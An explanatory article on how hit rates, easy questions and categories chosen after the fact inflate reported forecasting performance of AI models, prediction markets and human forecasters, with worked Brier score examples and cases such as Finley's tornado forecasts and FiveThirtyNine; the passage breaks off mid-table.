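# How hit rates and cherry-picked categories distort reported AI forecasting performance

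## Forecasts, outcomes and scores

A forecasting record lists predictions about events alongside their outcomes. Weather forecasters kept such records early, and Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, noted that people had already argued for more than half a century about how to score them. Researchers later kept similar records for predictions about elections, wars and economic figures. Forecasters now include language models, the AI programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, which can answer a question about a future event with a probability.

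Most people who rely on a forecaster see only a summary of the record, often the percentage of correct calls or a rank against human experts. That summary can look strong even when the forecaster has little skill, if most of the questions had obvious answers, the forecaster reported only the topics that went well, or some of the misses were left out.

### What a record holds

Each entry needs a question, a probability, the time at which the forecaster stated it, and an outcome. In early 2026, the online forecasting platform Metaculus asked whether OpenAI would file for a stock market listing before 15 March. The question has a deadline and written criteria, fixed in advance, for what counts as a yes. Metaculus compares such criteria to a legal contract, because if two careful readers interpret a question differently, one of them may get a bad score through no fault of their own.

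A question opens on one date, stops taking forecasts on another, and resolves when the platform's administrators record the outcome. They mark a question ambiguous if reports of the event conflict, and annul it if an assumption behind it turns out to be false. They don't score ambiguous or annulled questions, so even a careful record leaves some questions out through no one's fault.

On a yes/no question, the forecast is a single number, the probability of yes. Xu, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction*, write it as P(Z = 1 | I_t). Z is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not, and I_t is the information available before time t, when the forecaster answers. That time must come before the question settles, because someone who has seen the result is no longer forecasting. The record should include the time to show that the forecast met this condition,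 and because a probability stated the night before an election draws on far more information than one stated in the spring.

### Scoring a forecast by hand

The simplest score is the hit rate, also called accuracy, which is the share of questions on which the side given more than 50% turned out right. Suppose three forecasters give an event probabilities of 95%, 55% and 20%, and it happens. The first two each get a hit and the third gets a miss. Li, Li and Cong (2026), in *Can LLMs Predict the Future?*, use the same pair of numbers to show that 55% and 95% count as the same yes/no call. Somebody deciding how much to stake on the event would treat those two forecasts very differently.

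The Brier score keeps the difference. For each question, take the gap between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if not), square it, and average over all the questions. Lower is better. For the three forecasters:

- 95%: (1 − 0.95)² = 0.0025
- 55%: (1 − 0.55)² = 0.2025
- 20%: (1 − 0.20)² = 0.64

If the event had not happened, the same three would have scored 0.9025, 0.3025 and 0.04, so the confident forecaster would have scored worst. A forecaster who always says 50% scores 0.25 whatever happens, as *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting* (2026) notes. The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, meaning that forecasters get their best expected score by stating the probability they believe.

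Published Brier scores use more than one scale. Brier's original formula adds the squared gaps for "rain" and "no rain", so it runs from 0 to 2 and the 55% forecast above would get 0.405. The usual scale for yes/no questions today runs from 0 to 1. *Who has the best probabilities?* (2025), which scores forecasts of a football match with three possible results, halves Brier's sum and makes it negative, so that higher is better. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025) reports its Metaculus results on a scale from −1 to 0, where a constant 50% forecast gets −0.25.

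A score also needs to be compared with a baseline, a simple or freely available forecast that a forecaster must beat to show added skill. Brier scored ten real forecasts of rain, which come to 0.095 on the 0-to-1 scale. It rained on three of the ten occasions, so the base rate, meaning how often an event happens in a stated group of similar cases, was 30%. A baseline forecast of 30% every time would have scored 0.21. A skill score measures the improvement over the baseline, which here is 1 − 0.095/0.21, or about 55%. Ten forecasts are too few to prove much, and Brier pointed out that nobody knows the 30% beforehand. A forecaster working from past climate might have said 20% each time, which would have scored 0.22.

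A forecaster who said "no rain" on all ten occasions would have had a hit rate of 70% without any skill. An outcome is the favourite if informed people consider it much more likely than the alternatives before the forecast is made. It may be the favourite because of a lopsided base rate or because of what people know about the particular case, as when a champion plays an amateur.

A good score depends on calibration and discrimination. Calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and frequencies, so that events given 70% happen about 70% of the time. Discrimination is the ability to give higher probabilities to events that happen than to events that do not. Brier tabulated 85 rain forecasts that distinguished wetter occasions from drier ones, but whose high probabilities were much too high. It rained 7% of the time when the forecasters had put the chance of rain below 20%, and only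 half the time when they had put it at 80% or more. The constant 30% forecast was perfectly calibrated over those ten occasions but had no discrimination.

### Who is compared with whom

"AI" in a headline may mean a language model alone. Li and colleagues gave six Claude and Qwen models only the text of each question, without search. Metaculus' *FutureEval* (2026) ranks the major models on one fixed prompt, and in the spring tournament of that series those models also received a summary of the news.

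It may also mean a system that developers have built around one or more models. GreeneiBot2, which won the same tournament, runs several searches in parallel, passes the results to models and combines repeated runs, according to its maker. *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026) reports that prize-winning bots in the previous tournament made about 28 model calls per question, compared with 7 for the other bots. Some systems finish with Platt scaling, a fitted adjustment that makes the models' probabilities more or less extreme. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, puts plain models about six months behind the specialised systems, so a result for one kind does not necessarily hold for the other.

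The easiest human comparison to obtain is a crowd forecast. Metaculus takes the median of its users' probabilities and gives recent ones more weight. On a prediction market such as Polymarket, people buy and sell shares in an outcome, and the price serves as the crowd's probability.

Superforecasters and Pros are smaller groups with proven records, and they are easy to confuse. Superforecasters emerged from a geopolitical forecasting competition funded by the US intelligence community. Good Judgment's *Who are the Superforecasters?* describes a network of nearly 200 of them, and the company recruits new ones from the top performers on its public site. Metaculus picks Pros for their multi-year records. According to Metaculus, every Pro has at least 176 settled questions and the median Pro has more than 900, while superforecaster certification requires 100. The best AI systems now score about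 level with both groups, judging by the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* and, for Pros, Wilson's (2026) *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, where the Pros' lead was too small to distinguish from chance.

### Backtests and live tests

In a live test, forecasters commit to their probabilities before the outcomes exist. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) calls this the gold standard but adds that it can take months or years. Many researchers therefore run backtests, which use questions that have already settled and try to limit the system to what it could have known at some earlier date. Outcomes can still leak in through the model's training data or through later pages returned by its search tool. For example, Paleka and colleagues limited a web search for Nihon Hidankyo,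 which won the 2024 Nobel Peace Prize, to January through September of that year. The search returned a page dated January that highlighted the prize, which was not announced until October. *When Do Language Models Add Value?* (2026) used only forecast dates at least 31 days after each model's knowledge cutoff, the date at which its training data supposedly ends, but acknowledges that this cannot rule out leaks. Backtests are fast and often useful for comparing versions of a system, but they are weaker evidence of skill at predicting the future than live tests of the same size.

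### Five choices between a record and a headline

An invented record of eight questions, including the three forecasts scored above, shows how much the sentence people quote can differ from the full list.

| Question | Topic | Stated probability | Happened? | Squared gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Elections | 95% | Yes | 0.0025 |
| 2 | Elections | 90% | Yes | 0.0100 |
| 3 | Elections | 80% | Yes | 0.0400 |
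| 4 | Elections | 55% | Yes | 0.2025 |
| 5 | Economy | 10% | No | 0.0100 |
| 6 | Economy | 70% | No | 0.4900 |
| 7 | Economy | 20% | Yes | 0.6400 |
| 8 | Sport | 60% | No | 0.3600 |

The forecaster made five hits out of eight, a hit rate of 63%, and the Brier score is 0.219.

A hit rate depends partly on how the questions were chosen. Li and colleagues drew 3,000 questions from more than 600,000 settled ones on Polymarket. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* started from six months of Metaculus questions and dropped those about stock prices, those about other questions and those with little activity, which left 449. Filters like these can be sensible and still make the test harder or easier. If the invented list had four more questions whose answers were obvious in advance, and the forecaster got them all right, the hit rate would rise to 75%.

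**Which forecasts are kept.** Coverage is the share of eligible questions on which a forecaster gave a forecast. If this forecaster had skipped question 7, coverage would fall to seven in eight, the hit rate would rise to 71% and the Brier score would improve to 0.159. Scores also depend on when forecasts are counted, since people revise them as news comes in. In a discussion under *Exploring Metaculus community predictions*, the platform's crowd was reported to score 0.126 with forecasts from all times counted, but 0.092 on the default view, which uses the crowd's forecast at the time each question settles. The two figures may cover slightly different questions, so timing may not explain the whole difference.

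Questions 6, 7 and 8 count equally as misses in the hit rate, but question 7 alone accounts for more than a third of the total error under the Brier score. Question 4, although a hit, adds more to that error than the other four hits combined.

The size of a forecaster's improvement depends on the comparison. The invented record is 12% better than a constant forecast of 50%, but only 6% better than forecasting the base rate in the list, where five of eight events happened. A crowd that scored 0.15 would have beaten the same forecaster. Comparisons with people also depend on which questions each side answered and when. *July 2026 AI forecasts and rationales* (2026), from Bright Line Watch, a group of political scientists who monitor American democracy, sets expert, crowd and AI probabilities side by side and warns that their dates and coverage differ.

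The forecaster could truthfully advertise a perfect record on elections, four out of four. If the forecaster decided to single out elections only after the scores were in, elections are a post hoc category. Readers of the advertisement could not tell that the other four questions produced only one hit.

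## How easy questions raise a hit rate

Suppose a forecaster answers 100 yes/no questions. In 80 of them, one answer is a strong favourite, and it turns out to be correct 76 times. The other 20 are close, and the slight favourite is correct 11 times. A forecaster who always picks the favourite has a hit rate of 87%, and needs only a newspaper or a market price to identify the favourite.

The first four forecasters in this table all pick the favourites and differ only in the probability they state. The fifth makes its own picks on the close questions.

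| Probabilities stated | Hits on 80 easy questions | Hits on 20 close questions | Hit rate | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% on easy favourites, 55% on close ones | 76 | 11 | 87% | 0.0875 |
| 87% on every favourite | 76 | 11 | 87% | 0.1131 |
| 100% on every favourite | 76 | 11 | 87% | 0.1300 |
| 51% on every favourite | 76 | 11 | 87% | 0.2427 |
| 95% on easy favourites, 75% on own picks in close questions | 76 | 15 | 91% | 0.0755 |

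In the first row, the 76 easy hits add 0.0025 each to the total error and the four easy misses add 0.9025 each, for a subtotal of 3.80. The close questions add another 4.95, and dividing the sum by 100 gives 0.0875. The forecaster who always states 100% has no error on the hits and an error of 1 on each of the 13 misses. The forecaster who always states 51% scores barely better than a constant 50% would, yet has the same hit rate as the other three.

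The fifth forecaster did far better than the rest on the hard, close questions, getting 75% right against their 55%. But close questions make up only a fifth of the list, so that 20-point lead adds only four points to the overall hit rate. The lead could also be luck, since a forecaster with a 55% chance of getting each close question right would get 15 or more of the 20 right about one time in 18.

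The mix of questions also changes the hit rate, even when skill stays the same. A forecaster who always picks the favourite is right on 95% of the easy questions and 55% of the close ones, so their hit rate is 75% on a list that is half easy and 63% on one that is one-fifth easy. Comparing hit rates from different lists therefore doesn't show which forecaster is more skilled.

Easy questions also improve a forecaster's Brier score. The first forecaster scores 0.0475 on the easy questions and 0.2475 on the close ones, despite being perfectly calibrated on both. A calibrated forecaster who states a probability p can expect a Brier score of p(1 − p), which is small when p is near 0 or 1 and reaches 0.25 at 50%. The score still distinguishes the five forecasters above because they all answered the same questions.

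### Finley's tornado forecasts

Meteorologists argued about this problem in 1884. From March to May of that year, J. P. Finley, a sergeant in the US Army Signal Corps, forecast twice a day whether conditions in 18 districts of the central and eastern United States favoured tornadoes. Finley published the results in July, and more than 95% of the forecasts were correct overall. *The Finley Affair* (Murphy, 1996) pooled the forecasts into one table.

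| | Tornado occurred | No tornado occurred | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast "tornado" | 28 | 72 | 100 |
| Forecast "no tornado" | 23 | 2,680 | 2,703 |
| Total | 51 | 2,752 | 2,803 |

Finley was right in 28 forecasts of a tornado and 2,680 of no tornado, or 96.6% of the total. Two months after Finley's paper, G. K. Gilbert replied in the same journal that anyone could have said "no tornado" on all 2,803 occasions and been right 98.2% of the time. Gilbert identified a "serious fallacy" in treating the two kinds of forecast as equally difficult when tornadoes were so rare. Replacing every tornado warning with "no tornado" would have cut Finley's errors from 95 to 51, because it would have removed 72 false alarms and lost only 28 correct forecasts.

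Those warnings were still informative. A tornado followed 28% of them, compared with 0.9% of the "no tornado" forecasts and 1.8% of all occasions. So the hit rate ranks a forecaster who could partly distinguish the occasions when tornadoes were more likely below a rule that can't distinguish them at all.

Gilbert and the philosopher C. S. Peirce each proposed a replacement within months. Gilbert calculated that 100 warnings issued at random would have been correct about 1.8 times (100 × 51/2,803). He subtracted this number from both Finley's 28 correct warnings and the 123 occasions when a tornado was forecast or observed, which gives a score of (28 − 1.8)/(123 − 1.8), or 0.216. Peirce took the share of tornado occasions that Finley caught and subtracted the share of tornado-free occasions with a false alarm, which gives 28/51 − 72/2,752, or 0.523. Always forecasting "no tornado" scores zero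 on both measures. Finley scores higher on Peirce's measure because it divides the 72 false alarms by 2,752 tornado-free occasions, so they barely lower the score, while Gilbert's measure counts them among only 123 occasions with a tornado or a warning.

According to Murphy, Finley acknowledged that more than 800 reporting stations were too few to cover the districts, so some tornadoes may have gone unrecorded. The term "hit rate" can also mislead, because weather forecasters often use it for the share of events correctly predicted. CAWCR's *Finley Tornados*, a teaching page from an Australian weather research centre, uses this definition, which gives Finley a hit rate of 55%.

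### Fifty states out of fifty

In November 2012 the statistician Nate Silver, who ran the forecasting site FiveThirtyEight, correctly predicted the winner of the US presidential race in every state. Michigan Public's *Revenge of a Michigan nerd* (2012) reported that "Silver went 50 for 50", and the website Gawker called him "America's Chief Wizard".

Most of the 50 state calls were easy. Only four states finished with a margin under five percentage points: Florida (0.9), North Carolina (2.0), Ohio (3.0) and Virginia (3.9). In *Was Nate Silver the Most Accurate 2012 Election Pundit*, Branwen (2012) tested a baseline that copied the 2008 map and got 48 states right, missing only Indiana and North Carolina. Plain poll averages got 49 right, according to Hot Air's *RCP poll averages predicted 49 of 50 states* (2012), so Silver could beat them by at most one state.

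Silver's forecast gave Barack Obama a 50.3% chance of winning Florida. If Mitt Romney had won the state, Silver's hit rate would have fallen from 100% to 98%, but his Brier score over the 50 states and Washington, DC would have worsened by only about 0.0001.

Branwen found that Sam Wang and a co-author, Ferguson, got Florida wrong but had a better (lower) Brier score on the state races than Silver, at 0.0076 against 0.0091. The political scientist Drew Linzer beat both with 0.0038 but received much less attention. Copying the 2008 map scored 0.0392, so all three forecasts improved on that baseline, although a count of correct states would barely show it.

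Harder questions separated the forecasters more. In the Princeton Election Consortium's *Feeding Karl Rove a bug*, Wang's group reported 10 correct calls out of 10 on close Senate races, compared with Silver's 8 out of 10. Silver had put 92% on the Republican who lost in North Dakota. Ten races are a small sample, and one of the competitors chose the comparison, but the 20-point gap is ten times as large as the difference one state makes to a hit rate in the presidential count.

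Silver's model also did well in states that were hard to predict. A viewpoint article published by the operations research society INFORMS (2013) compared the model's predicted vote shares in 30 states with a plain poll average. In the swing states, the poll average underestimated Obama's share, and Silver's model removed roughly 75% of that error. In the other 19 states, the model and the poll average did about equally well, so pooling all 30 made the model's advantage look smaller.

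### The accuracy claims of prediction markets

Polymarket publishes hit rates for its prices at fixed times before each market settles. It counts a price as correct if the outcome leading at that time turned out to be right. One copy of the company's accuracy page lists a hit rate of 98.6% four hours ahead, and another lists 95.4%.

| Time before settlement | First copy | Second copy |
|---|---|---|
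| 4 hours | 98.6% | 95.4% |
| 12 hours | 96.9% | 89.4% |
| 1 day | 96.3% | 88.2% |
| 1 week | 94.1% | 88.8% |
| 1 month | 90.1% | 91.9% |

In the first copy, accuracy rises as the outcome approaches, as it should when traders learn more. In the second, prices a month ahead are more accurate than prices a day ahead. Traders are unlikely to have known less at the end, so the rows probably cover different questions. A market has a month-ahead price only if it was open a month before it settled, and long-running markets include many long shots. Alex McCullough, the data scientist whose public dashboard made Polymarket's accuracy widely known, gave the example of a market on Gavin Newsom winning the 2024 presidential election. CoinDesk's *Polymarket is 90% Accurate in Predicting World Events* (2025) reports that people traded $54 million on that question, and that its obvious answer counted towards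 the platform's long-range accuracy.

The first copy also shows that 73.8% of the markets settled as "No", so answering "No" to everything would have given a hit rate of about 74%. Many of those "No" answers come from contests with several candidates, in which each candidate has a separate yes/no contract. If a race has 30 candidates and no contract is priced above 50%, the market counts as predicting "No" for all of them. It is wrong about the winner and right about the other 29, which gives it a hit rate of 97%.

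This structure affects a large part of the record. An unsigned analysis of trades up to February 2026, *Polymarket's Binary Markets Are Well-Calibrated. Here's What "92% Accuracy" Misses*, covers about 80,000 contracts with a price from the day before. Around 75% of the contracts in multi-candidate markets were priced below 10% or above 90%, compared with about 54% of those in plain yes/no markets. Among yes/no contracts priced between 10% and 90%, the hit rate was 68% for sport, 72% for politics and 79% for cryptocurrency. The prices were good probabilities. For example, yes/no contracts priced at 60–70% came true 68% of the time.

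McCullough had already tried to remove one kind of easy question: markets that had not yet formally settled but whose outcome was already known. Prices in these markets sit near 0 or 100%, so including them counts known results as correct forecasts. According to CoinDesk, McCullough removed those with prices above 90% or below 10%. The remaining markets were 90% accurate a month ahead and 94% accurate four hours ahead. Polymarket's description of its own method mentions no such exclusion. If Polymarket made none, that may partly explain its higher figure of 98.6%, though the questions had also changed.

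Easy questions also improve Brier scores, where lower is better. In October 2025, the Marginal Revolution blog post *Prediction Markets Are Very Accurate* praised Polymarket for a score of 0.0581 across some 90,000 predictions made 12 hours ahead, and quoted McCullough's remark that sports betting lines usually score between 0.18 and 0.22. But bookmakers mostly price matches that either side could win, and even a perfectly calibrated forecaster who says 70% every time can expect a score of 0.21. Polymarket's own basketball prices score in the bookmakers' range. The Laidlaw Scholars Network's *Polymarket Calibration Analysis Across 4 Domains* reports scores of 0.216 five days before a game and 0.199 an hour before, with hit rates of 66% and 68%.

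Comparing forecasters on matched questions avoids this difficulty because neither side has easier questions than the other. Polymarket's chief executive, Shayne Coplan, told *60 Minutes* that the platform was "the most accurate thing we have as mankind right now". In *Testing Polymarket's "Most Accurate" Claim*, Karvetski compared Polymarket with superforecasters on 25 central bank meetings and found an average Brier score of 0.102 for the superforecasters and 0.126 for Polymarket. Karvetski works for Good Judgment, which sells the superforecasters' predictions, and 25 interest-rate decisions cover a narrow field.

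### Kalshi and the Vanderbilt study

Joshua Clinton and TzuFeng Huang, of Vanderbilt University, found much lower figures for elections. In *Prediction Markets* (2025), they examined more than 2,500 political markets from the last five weeks of the 2024 US presidential campaign. They reported that 93% of markets on the exchange PredictIt predicted the outcome better than chance, compared with 78% on Kalshi, another US exchange, and 67% on Polymarket. According to a revised abstract, these figures describe prices on the eve of the election.

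The mix of questions matters here too, but this time it lowers the bigger platforms' hit rates. Kalshi and especially Polymarket offered bets on a candidate's exact winning margin, or on whether a candidate would say a particular word in a speech. Good Authority's *The perils of election prediction markets* (2025) explains that these niche markets were the least accurate. After Clinton and Huang allowed for the type of market, Kalshi and Polymarket no longer differed significantly, though PredictIt stayed ahead of both. The mix of questions can therefore give Polymarket a hit rate of 67% in one count and 96% in another, both about a day before the outcome, even if its traders are equally good in both.

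Kalshi rejected the test. Its head of media relations, Jack Such, told DL News in *Are Polymarket and Kalshi as reliable as they say* that the right measure is calibration, by which he said Kalshi is "almost perfectly accurate". Clinton replied that the paper's accuracy results mattered less than its finding that prices for the same outcome differed between exchanges and that their daily changes were largely unrelated.

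Such is right that a good market will often be on the wrong side of 50%. If it prices 100 events at 60% and 40 of them don't happen, those 40 misses are evidence that the prices were sound. But the forecaster who stated 87% for every favourite in the table of 100 questions was also perfectly calibrated, so Kalshi would need to show discrimination as well. Good calibration also would not answer Clinton's complaint that exchanges disagreed about the same event.

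In August 2026, Polymarket and Kalshi both gave Francesca Hong about a 95% chance of winning the primary for governor of Wisconsin, but David Crowley won by less than half a percentage point. Fortune (2026) reported that Polymarket deleted a boastful post that had put Hong's chance at 96%. Kalshi's founders argued that one outcome does not invalidate a forecast. They have a point, since four of the 80 strong favourites in the invented record also lost. By the same reasoning, a single correct call at 95% is weak evidence that a market forecasts well.

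### FiveThirtyNine

A similar dispute arose over an AI system in September 2024. The Center for AI Safety, a US non-profit, announced a bot called FiveThirtyNine, a play on the name of Silver's site. Silver had recently guessed that AI was 15 or 20 years away from superhuman forecasting. In *Superhuman Automated Forecasting*, Phan, Zeng and colleagues (2024) replied that their bot had already reached that level. It used GPT-4o, then a leading OpenAI model, to search for news, list reasons for and against an outcome, weigh them and state a probability.

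The evidence was a backtest on 177 Metaculus questions, in which the bot's accuracy was 87.7% (±1.4 points) and the crowd's was 87.0%. That is slightly more than 155 correct calls for the bot and 154 for the crowd. No whole number of correct calls rounds to 87.7%, so the bot's figure is probably an average over several runs, and the ±1.4 probably measures how much those runs varied.

A different set of 177 questions would probably have moved the result by more than that. The standard error of a hit rate h on n questions is √(h(1 − h)/n), or about 2.5 points for a hit rate of 87% on 177 questions. The bot and the crowd answered the same questions, so the uncertainty in the gap between them depends on how often they made opposite calls. If they disagreed nine times, for instance, a lead of one question would mean the bot was right five times and the crowd four, which is too small a difference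 to show that the bot was more skilled.

The Brier scores were also close, and the bot beat the crowd's 0.0952 only after Platt scaling improved its own score from 0.0999 to 0.0934. Making probabilities more extreme can improve a Brier score without moving any forecast across 50%, so this gain need not mean that the bot picked the right outcome more often. FutureSearch's *Contra papers claiming superhuman AI forecasting* objected that the bot won only after such processing, and suggested asking whether it would still win if the crowd's forecasts were adjusted the same way. FutureSearch sells AI forecasting and disclosed that a simple bot with superhuman skill would make much of its work obsolete. The objection stands regardless, because adjusting only one side's forecasts makes the comparison unequal.

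Danny Halawi, who had led development of an earlier AI forecasting system, then ran the bot's published code on 324 other questions, all opened after November 2023. The bot's Brier score was 0.195 and the crowd's was 0.141. The bot trailed the crowd by 0.054, about as much as it beat a constant forecast of 50%.

The second set seems to have been harder, since the crowd's score rose from 0.095 to 0.141. Easy questions could have hidden the bot's weakness in the first test, just as the 80 favourites almost hide the difference between 55% and 75% in the invented record. Later information may also have helped the bot, since critics found ways it could have leaked into the original backtest. Halawi's retest was a single replication by an outside researcher, and some readers wanted another before they accepted it. Still, it shows that a tie on 177 questions was too little to establish that the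 bot matched the crowd in general.

Phan and colleagues had defended the word "superhuman" in the announcement. They used it to mean roughly crowd-level accuracy, reasoning that crowds outperform nearly all individuals, and compared this with calling image classifiers superhuman on a standard test even though doctored images can fool them. They also acknowledged that the bot did poorly on very recent events and on questions about to be settled, gave a probability even when a question made no sense, sometimes produced inconsistent probabilities, and had not been tested on financial markets. These caveats are frank, but they don't address the headline's main weakness, which was that a gap of 0.7 points on 177 questions could prove little.

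*Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters* (2025) tested models on 464 Metaculus questions. The newest models at the time appeared to beat the crowd but trailed a group of experts. The best systems have since roughly closed the gap with the experts.

### When a hit rate is informative

A hit rate is most useful when the questions are balanced, so that always answering "yes" or always answering "no" gets about half of them right. Finley's list was badly unbalanced, and Polymarket's was moderately so. But even balanced questions can be easy. Obama won 26 of the 50 states in 2012, so asking "Will Obama win this state?" for each state gave an almost perfectly balanced set, yet predicting the same results as in 2008 would have been right for 96% of the states.

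The questions also have to be hard, meaning that informed people would have disagreed about the answers beforehand. One check is to report the hit rate separately for questions that an earlier crowd forecast or market price put between, say, 30% and 70%. These questions should be chosen using that outside forecast rather than the forecaster's own probabilities, because otherwise a forecaster could exclude a difficult question by sounding sure about it. For the 20 close questions in the invented record, the report would then show hit rates of 55% for the favourites and 75% for the better forecaster.

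Hard questions need larger samples. At a hit rate near 55%, the standard error is 11 percentage points with 20 questions and about 3.5 points with 200. *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters* cites a 2023 calculation on a similar problem, which found that a forecaster whose probabilities contained a good deal of noise would beat a perfect forecaster in 24% of 50-question tournaments.

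A hit rate needs to be compared with a baseline on the same questions. Polymarket's 68% on basketball games could be excellent or ordinary, depending on how often the bookmakers' favourite won those games. *Hypermind Accuracy Report* (Servan-Schreiber, 2026), the forecasting company's review of 1,141 settled markets from 12 years of trading, includes a baseline forecaster who always expects the status quo to continue. On the company's yes/no questions, that forecaster did worse than chance, so Hypermind's traders could not have earned their good scores there just by betting that nothing would change.

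## Categories picked after the scores are known

A forecaster can answer a fair mix of questions, publish honest scores and still mislead people by choosing which part of the record to talk about. The invented forecaster who advertised a perfect record on elections did this with only eight questions. Longer records offer more parts to choose from. People can sort questions by topic, platform, how far in the future the outcome was or how sure the crowd was, and every way of sorting creates new categories, some of which will look good by luck.

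### How chance produces a strong area

Suppose a forecaster is as good as the crowd, and both answer 180 questions, 20 in each of nine categories. The difference on each question is the crowd's squared gap minus the forecaster's, so a positive number means the forecaster did better. These differences average zero in the long run, but they vary from question to question. If their standard deviation is 0.15, each category's average has a standard error of 0.15/√20, or about 0.034.

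The forecaster is as likely to trail as to lead in any one category. But the highest of nine independent draws from a normal distribution is, on average, 1.485 standard errors above the mean. The forecaster's best category should therefore show a lead of about 0.05, nearly as large as the crowd's lead over FiveThirtyNine in Halawi's retest. The worst category should show a deficit of the same size, so the best and worst will typically appear about 0.10 apart, even though the forecaster is equally good in every category.

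Testing each category for statistical significance does not solve the problem. In a one-sided 5% test, a lead counts as significant if chance alone would produce one that large less than one time in 20, which here means a lead above 0.055. If only chance is at work, each category has a 95% chance of staying below that threshold, and all nine stay below it with probability 0.95⁹, or 63%. There is therefore a 37% chance that at least one category passes the test.

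| Categories of 20 questions | Expected lead in the best one | Chance that at least one passes the test |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 5% |
| 3 | 0.028 | 14% |
| 9 | 0.050 | 37% |
| 20 | 0.063 | 64% |

Adding questions makes the false lead smaller but no less likely to pass the significance test. With 200 questions in each of the nine categories, the best category would lead by only 0.016 on average, but the chance that at least one category passes would still be 37%.

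Even a forecaster who is worse than the crowd can usually report a category where they beat it. If the true deficit is 0.02 in each of the nine categories, the forecaster will beat the crowd in at least one of them about 19 times in 20.

The most impressive figures tend to come from the smallest categories. *Prediction Arena*, a 2026 test in which six AI models bet on Kalshi, reports a 100% win rate for Claude Opus 4.5 on cryptocurrency, based on only two contracts. Anyone betting on two coin tosses would win both a quarter of the time, so the result is weak evidence of skill. *Prediction Arena* nonetheless calls it "small but interesting" and suggests that the crypto markets may have been mispriced.

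### Six models and nine domains

The Polymarket study by Li and colleagues, published in September 2026, sorts its 3,000 questions into nine domains. Its main category results cover the about 1,500 questions that settled on or after 30 June 2025. The table below leaves out two domains with fewer than 20 questions and a domain called "other", which holds half of the 1,500.

| Model | Brier score, all domains | Best domain | Worst domain |
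|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.186 | Weather, 0.126 | Sport, 0.195 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.189 | Geopolitics, 0.138 | Sport, 0.205 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.183 | Geopolitics, 0.102 | Sport, 0.205 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.192 | Weather, 0.129 | Geopolitics, 0.229 |
| Qwen 7B | 0.234 | Geopolitics, 0.149 | Science and technology, 0.274 |
| Qwen 32B | 0.210 | Geopolitics, 0.143 | Sport, 0.216 |

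The lowest score in the study is in one of the omitted domains, entertainment, where Sonnet 4.6 scored 0.036, against 0.189 overall. That score comes from only 10 questions, so it is weak evidence of skill at predicting awards and box-office results. The other five models each answered 14 entertainment questions and scored between 0.150 and 0.219. Sonnet 4.6 has fewer because some of its replies did not contain a readable probability. If it had put 66% on the wrong outcome in each of the four missing questions, its score would have risen to 0.150, the same as Sonnet 4.5's.

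The confidence intervals in the study imply that a model's score on a single question has a standard deviation of about 0.2, so an average over 10 questions has a standard error of about 0.063. Sonnet 4.6's entertainment score is 2.4 standard errors below its overall score. That gap would be notable in a domain chosen beforehand, but it is much less so for the lowest of 54 results (six models in nine domains). Some of the answers may also have been in Sonnet 4.6's training data, which runs to January 2026, well after many of these questions settled. Li and colleagues mark domains with fewer than 20 questions as "directional only" and leave them out of their list of best and worst.

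The weather result looks more solid. Three of the four Claude models scored between 0.123 and 0.129 on 115 weather questions, about three standard errors below their overall scores, which is unlikely to be luck even after allowing for nine domains. These are not three independent confirmations, though, because the models answered the same questions and tended to get the same ones wrong. The study also compares its models with a base rate but not with market prices, so the low scores may reflect easy questions rather than skill.

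The 34 geopolitics questions were Opus 4.1's best domain and Opus 4.6's worst, with a gap of 0.127 between the two models. Over all the questions, the models are only 0.009 apart, and the geopolitics questions account for roughly 30% of that difference despite being about 2% of the total. Someone who saw only each model's best domain might conclude that Opus 4.1 was especially good at forecasting geopolitics and that its successor had lost that ability.

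If the 34 questions are independent, chance alone does not easily explain the gap. The published interval for the two Opus models implies a standard deviation of about 0.16 in their per-question difference, which also suggests that 0.15 was a realistic figure for the invented forecaster. Over 34 questions that gives a standard error of 0.027, so the gap is more than four standard errors. But prediction markets often list several contracts on one event, such as a ceasefire by July, by August or by September, and a model that misjudges the event gets all of them wrong. If the 34 questions depended on only a handful of events, the gap is weaker evidence than four standard errors would suggest.

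Karkar and Chopra (2026), in *Future Is Unevenly Distributed*, also found that models did well on geopolitics. They gave four models 25 questions in each of six categories, once with news articles and once without. Every model had its highest hit rate in geopolitics both times, from 76% to 88%. A single answer moves the hit rate by four points, and all eight results come from the same 25 questions. Many of those questions may have been easy because wars and treaties seldom happen by a given deadline, but the study has no crowd forecast to check this against.

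The reported Brier scores are less reliable than the hit rates. GPT-4.1 got 22 of the 25 geopolitics questions right without news, but its Brier score is reported as 0.40. The worst possible score with 22 hits and three misses is (22 × 0.25 + 3 × 1)/25, or 0.34. The models were prompted for a yes/no answer and a confidence level, but the scoring formula uses the probability of yes. A correct "no" given with 85% confidence may therefore have been scored as an 85% probability of yes.

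### The system that beat the crowd "in some settings"

Before testing FiveThirtyNine, Halawi helped build the best-known early attempt at human-level AI forecasting. The system, described in *Approaching Human-Level Forecasting with Language Models* (Halawi, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), searched for news, summarised the relevant articles and passed them to two versions of GPT-4. It combined six forecasts using a trimmed mean, an average that discounts the extremes. In a backtest on 914 questions from five platforms, with forecasts at up to five dates per question, the system had a Brier score of 0.179, compared with 0.149 for the crowd. Its hit rate was 71.5%, and the crowd's was 77.0%.

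The crowd did better overall, but according to the abstract, the system comes close to the crowd on average "and in some settings surpasses it". Halawi and colleagues looked for those settings in a validation set of 840 other questions, which they also used to tune the system. On these questions, the system did best against the crowd when the crowd was unsure, at the earlier dates, and when the search returned many relevant articles. They turned these patterns into rules for when the system should forecast, then applied the rules to the 914 test questions.

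| Rule | Share of forecasts kept | System | Crowd | System's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | 100% | 0.179 | 0.149 | −0.030 |
| Crowd forecast between 30% and 70% | 51% | 0.238 | 0.240 | 0.002 |
| First three of the five dates | 66% | 0.185 | 0.161 | −0.024 |
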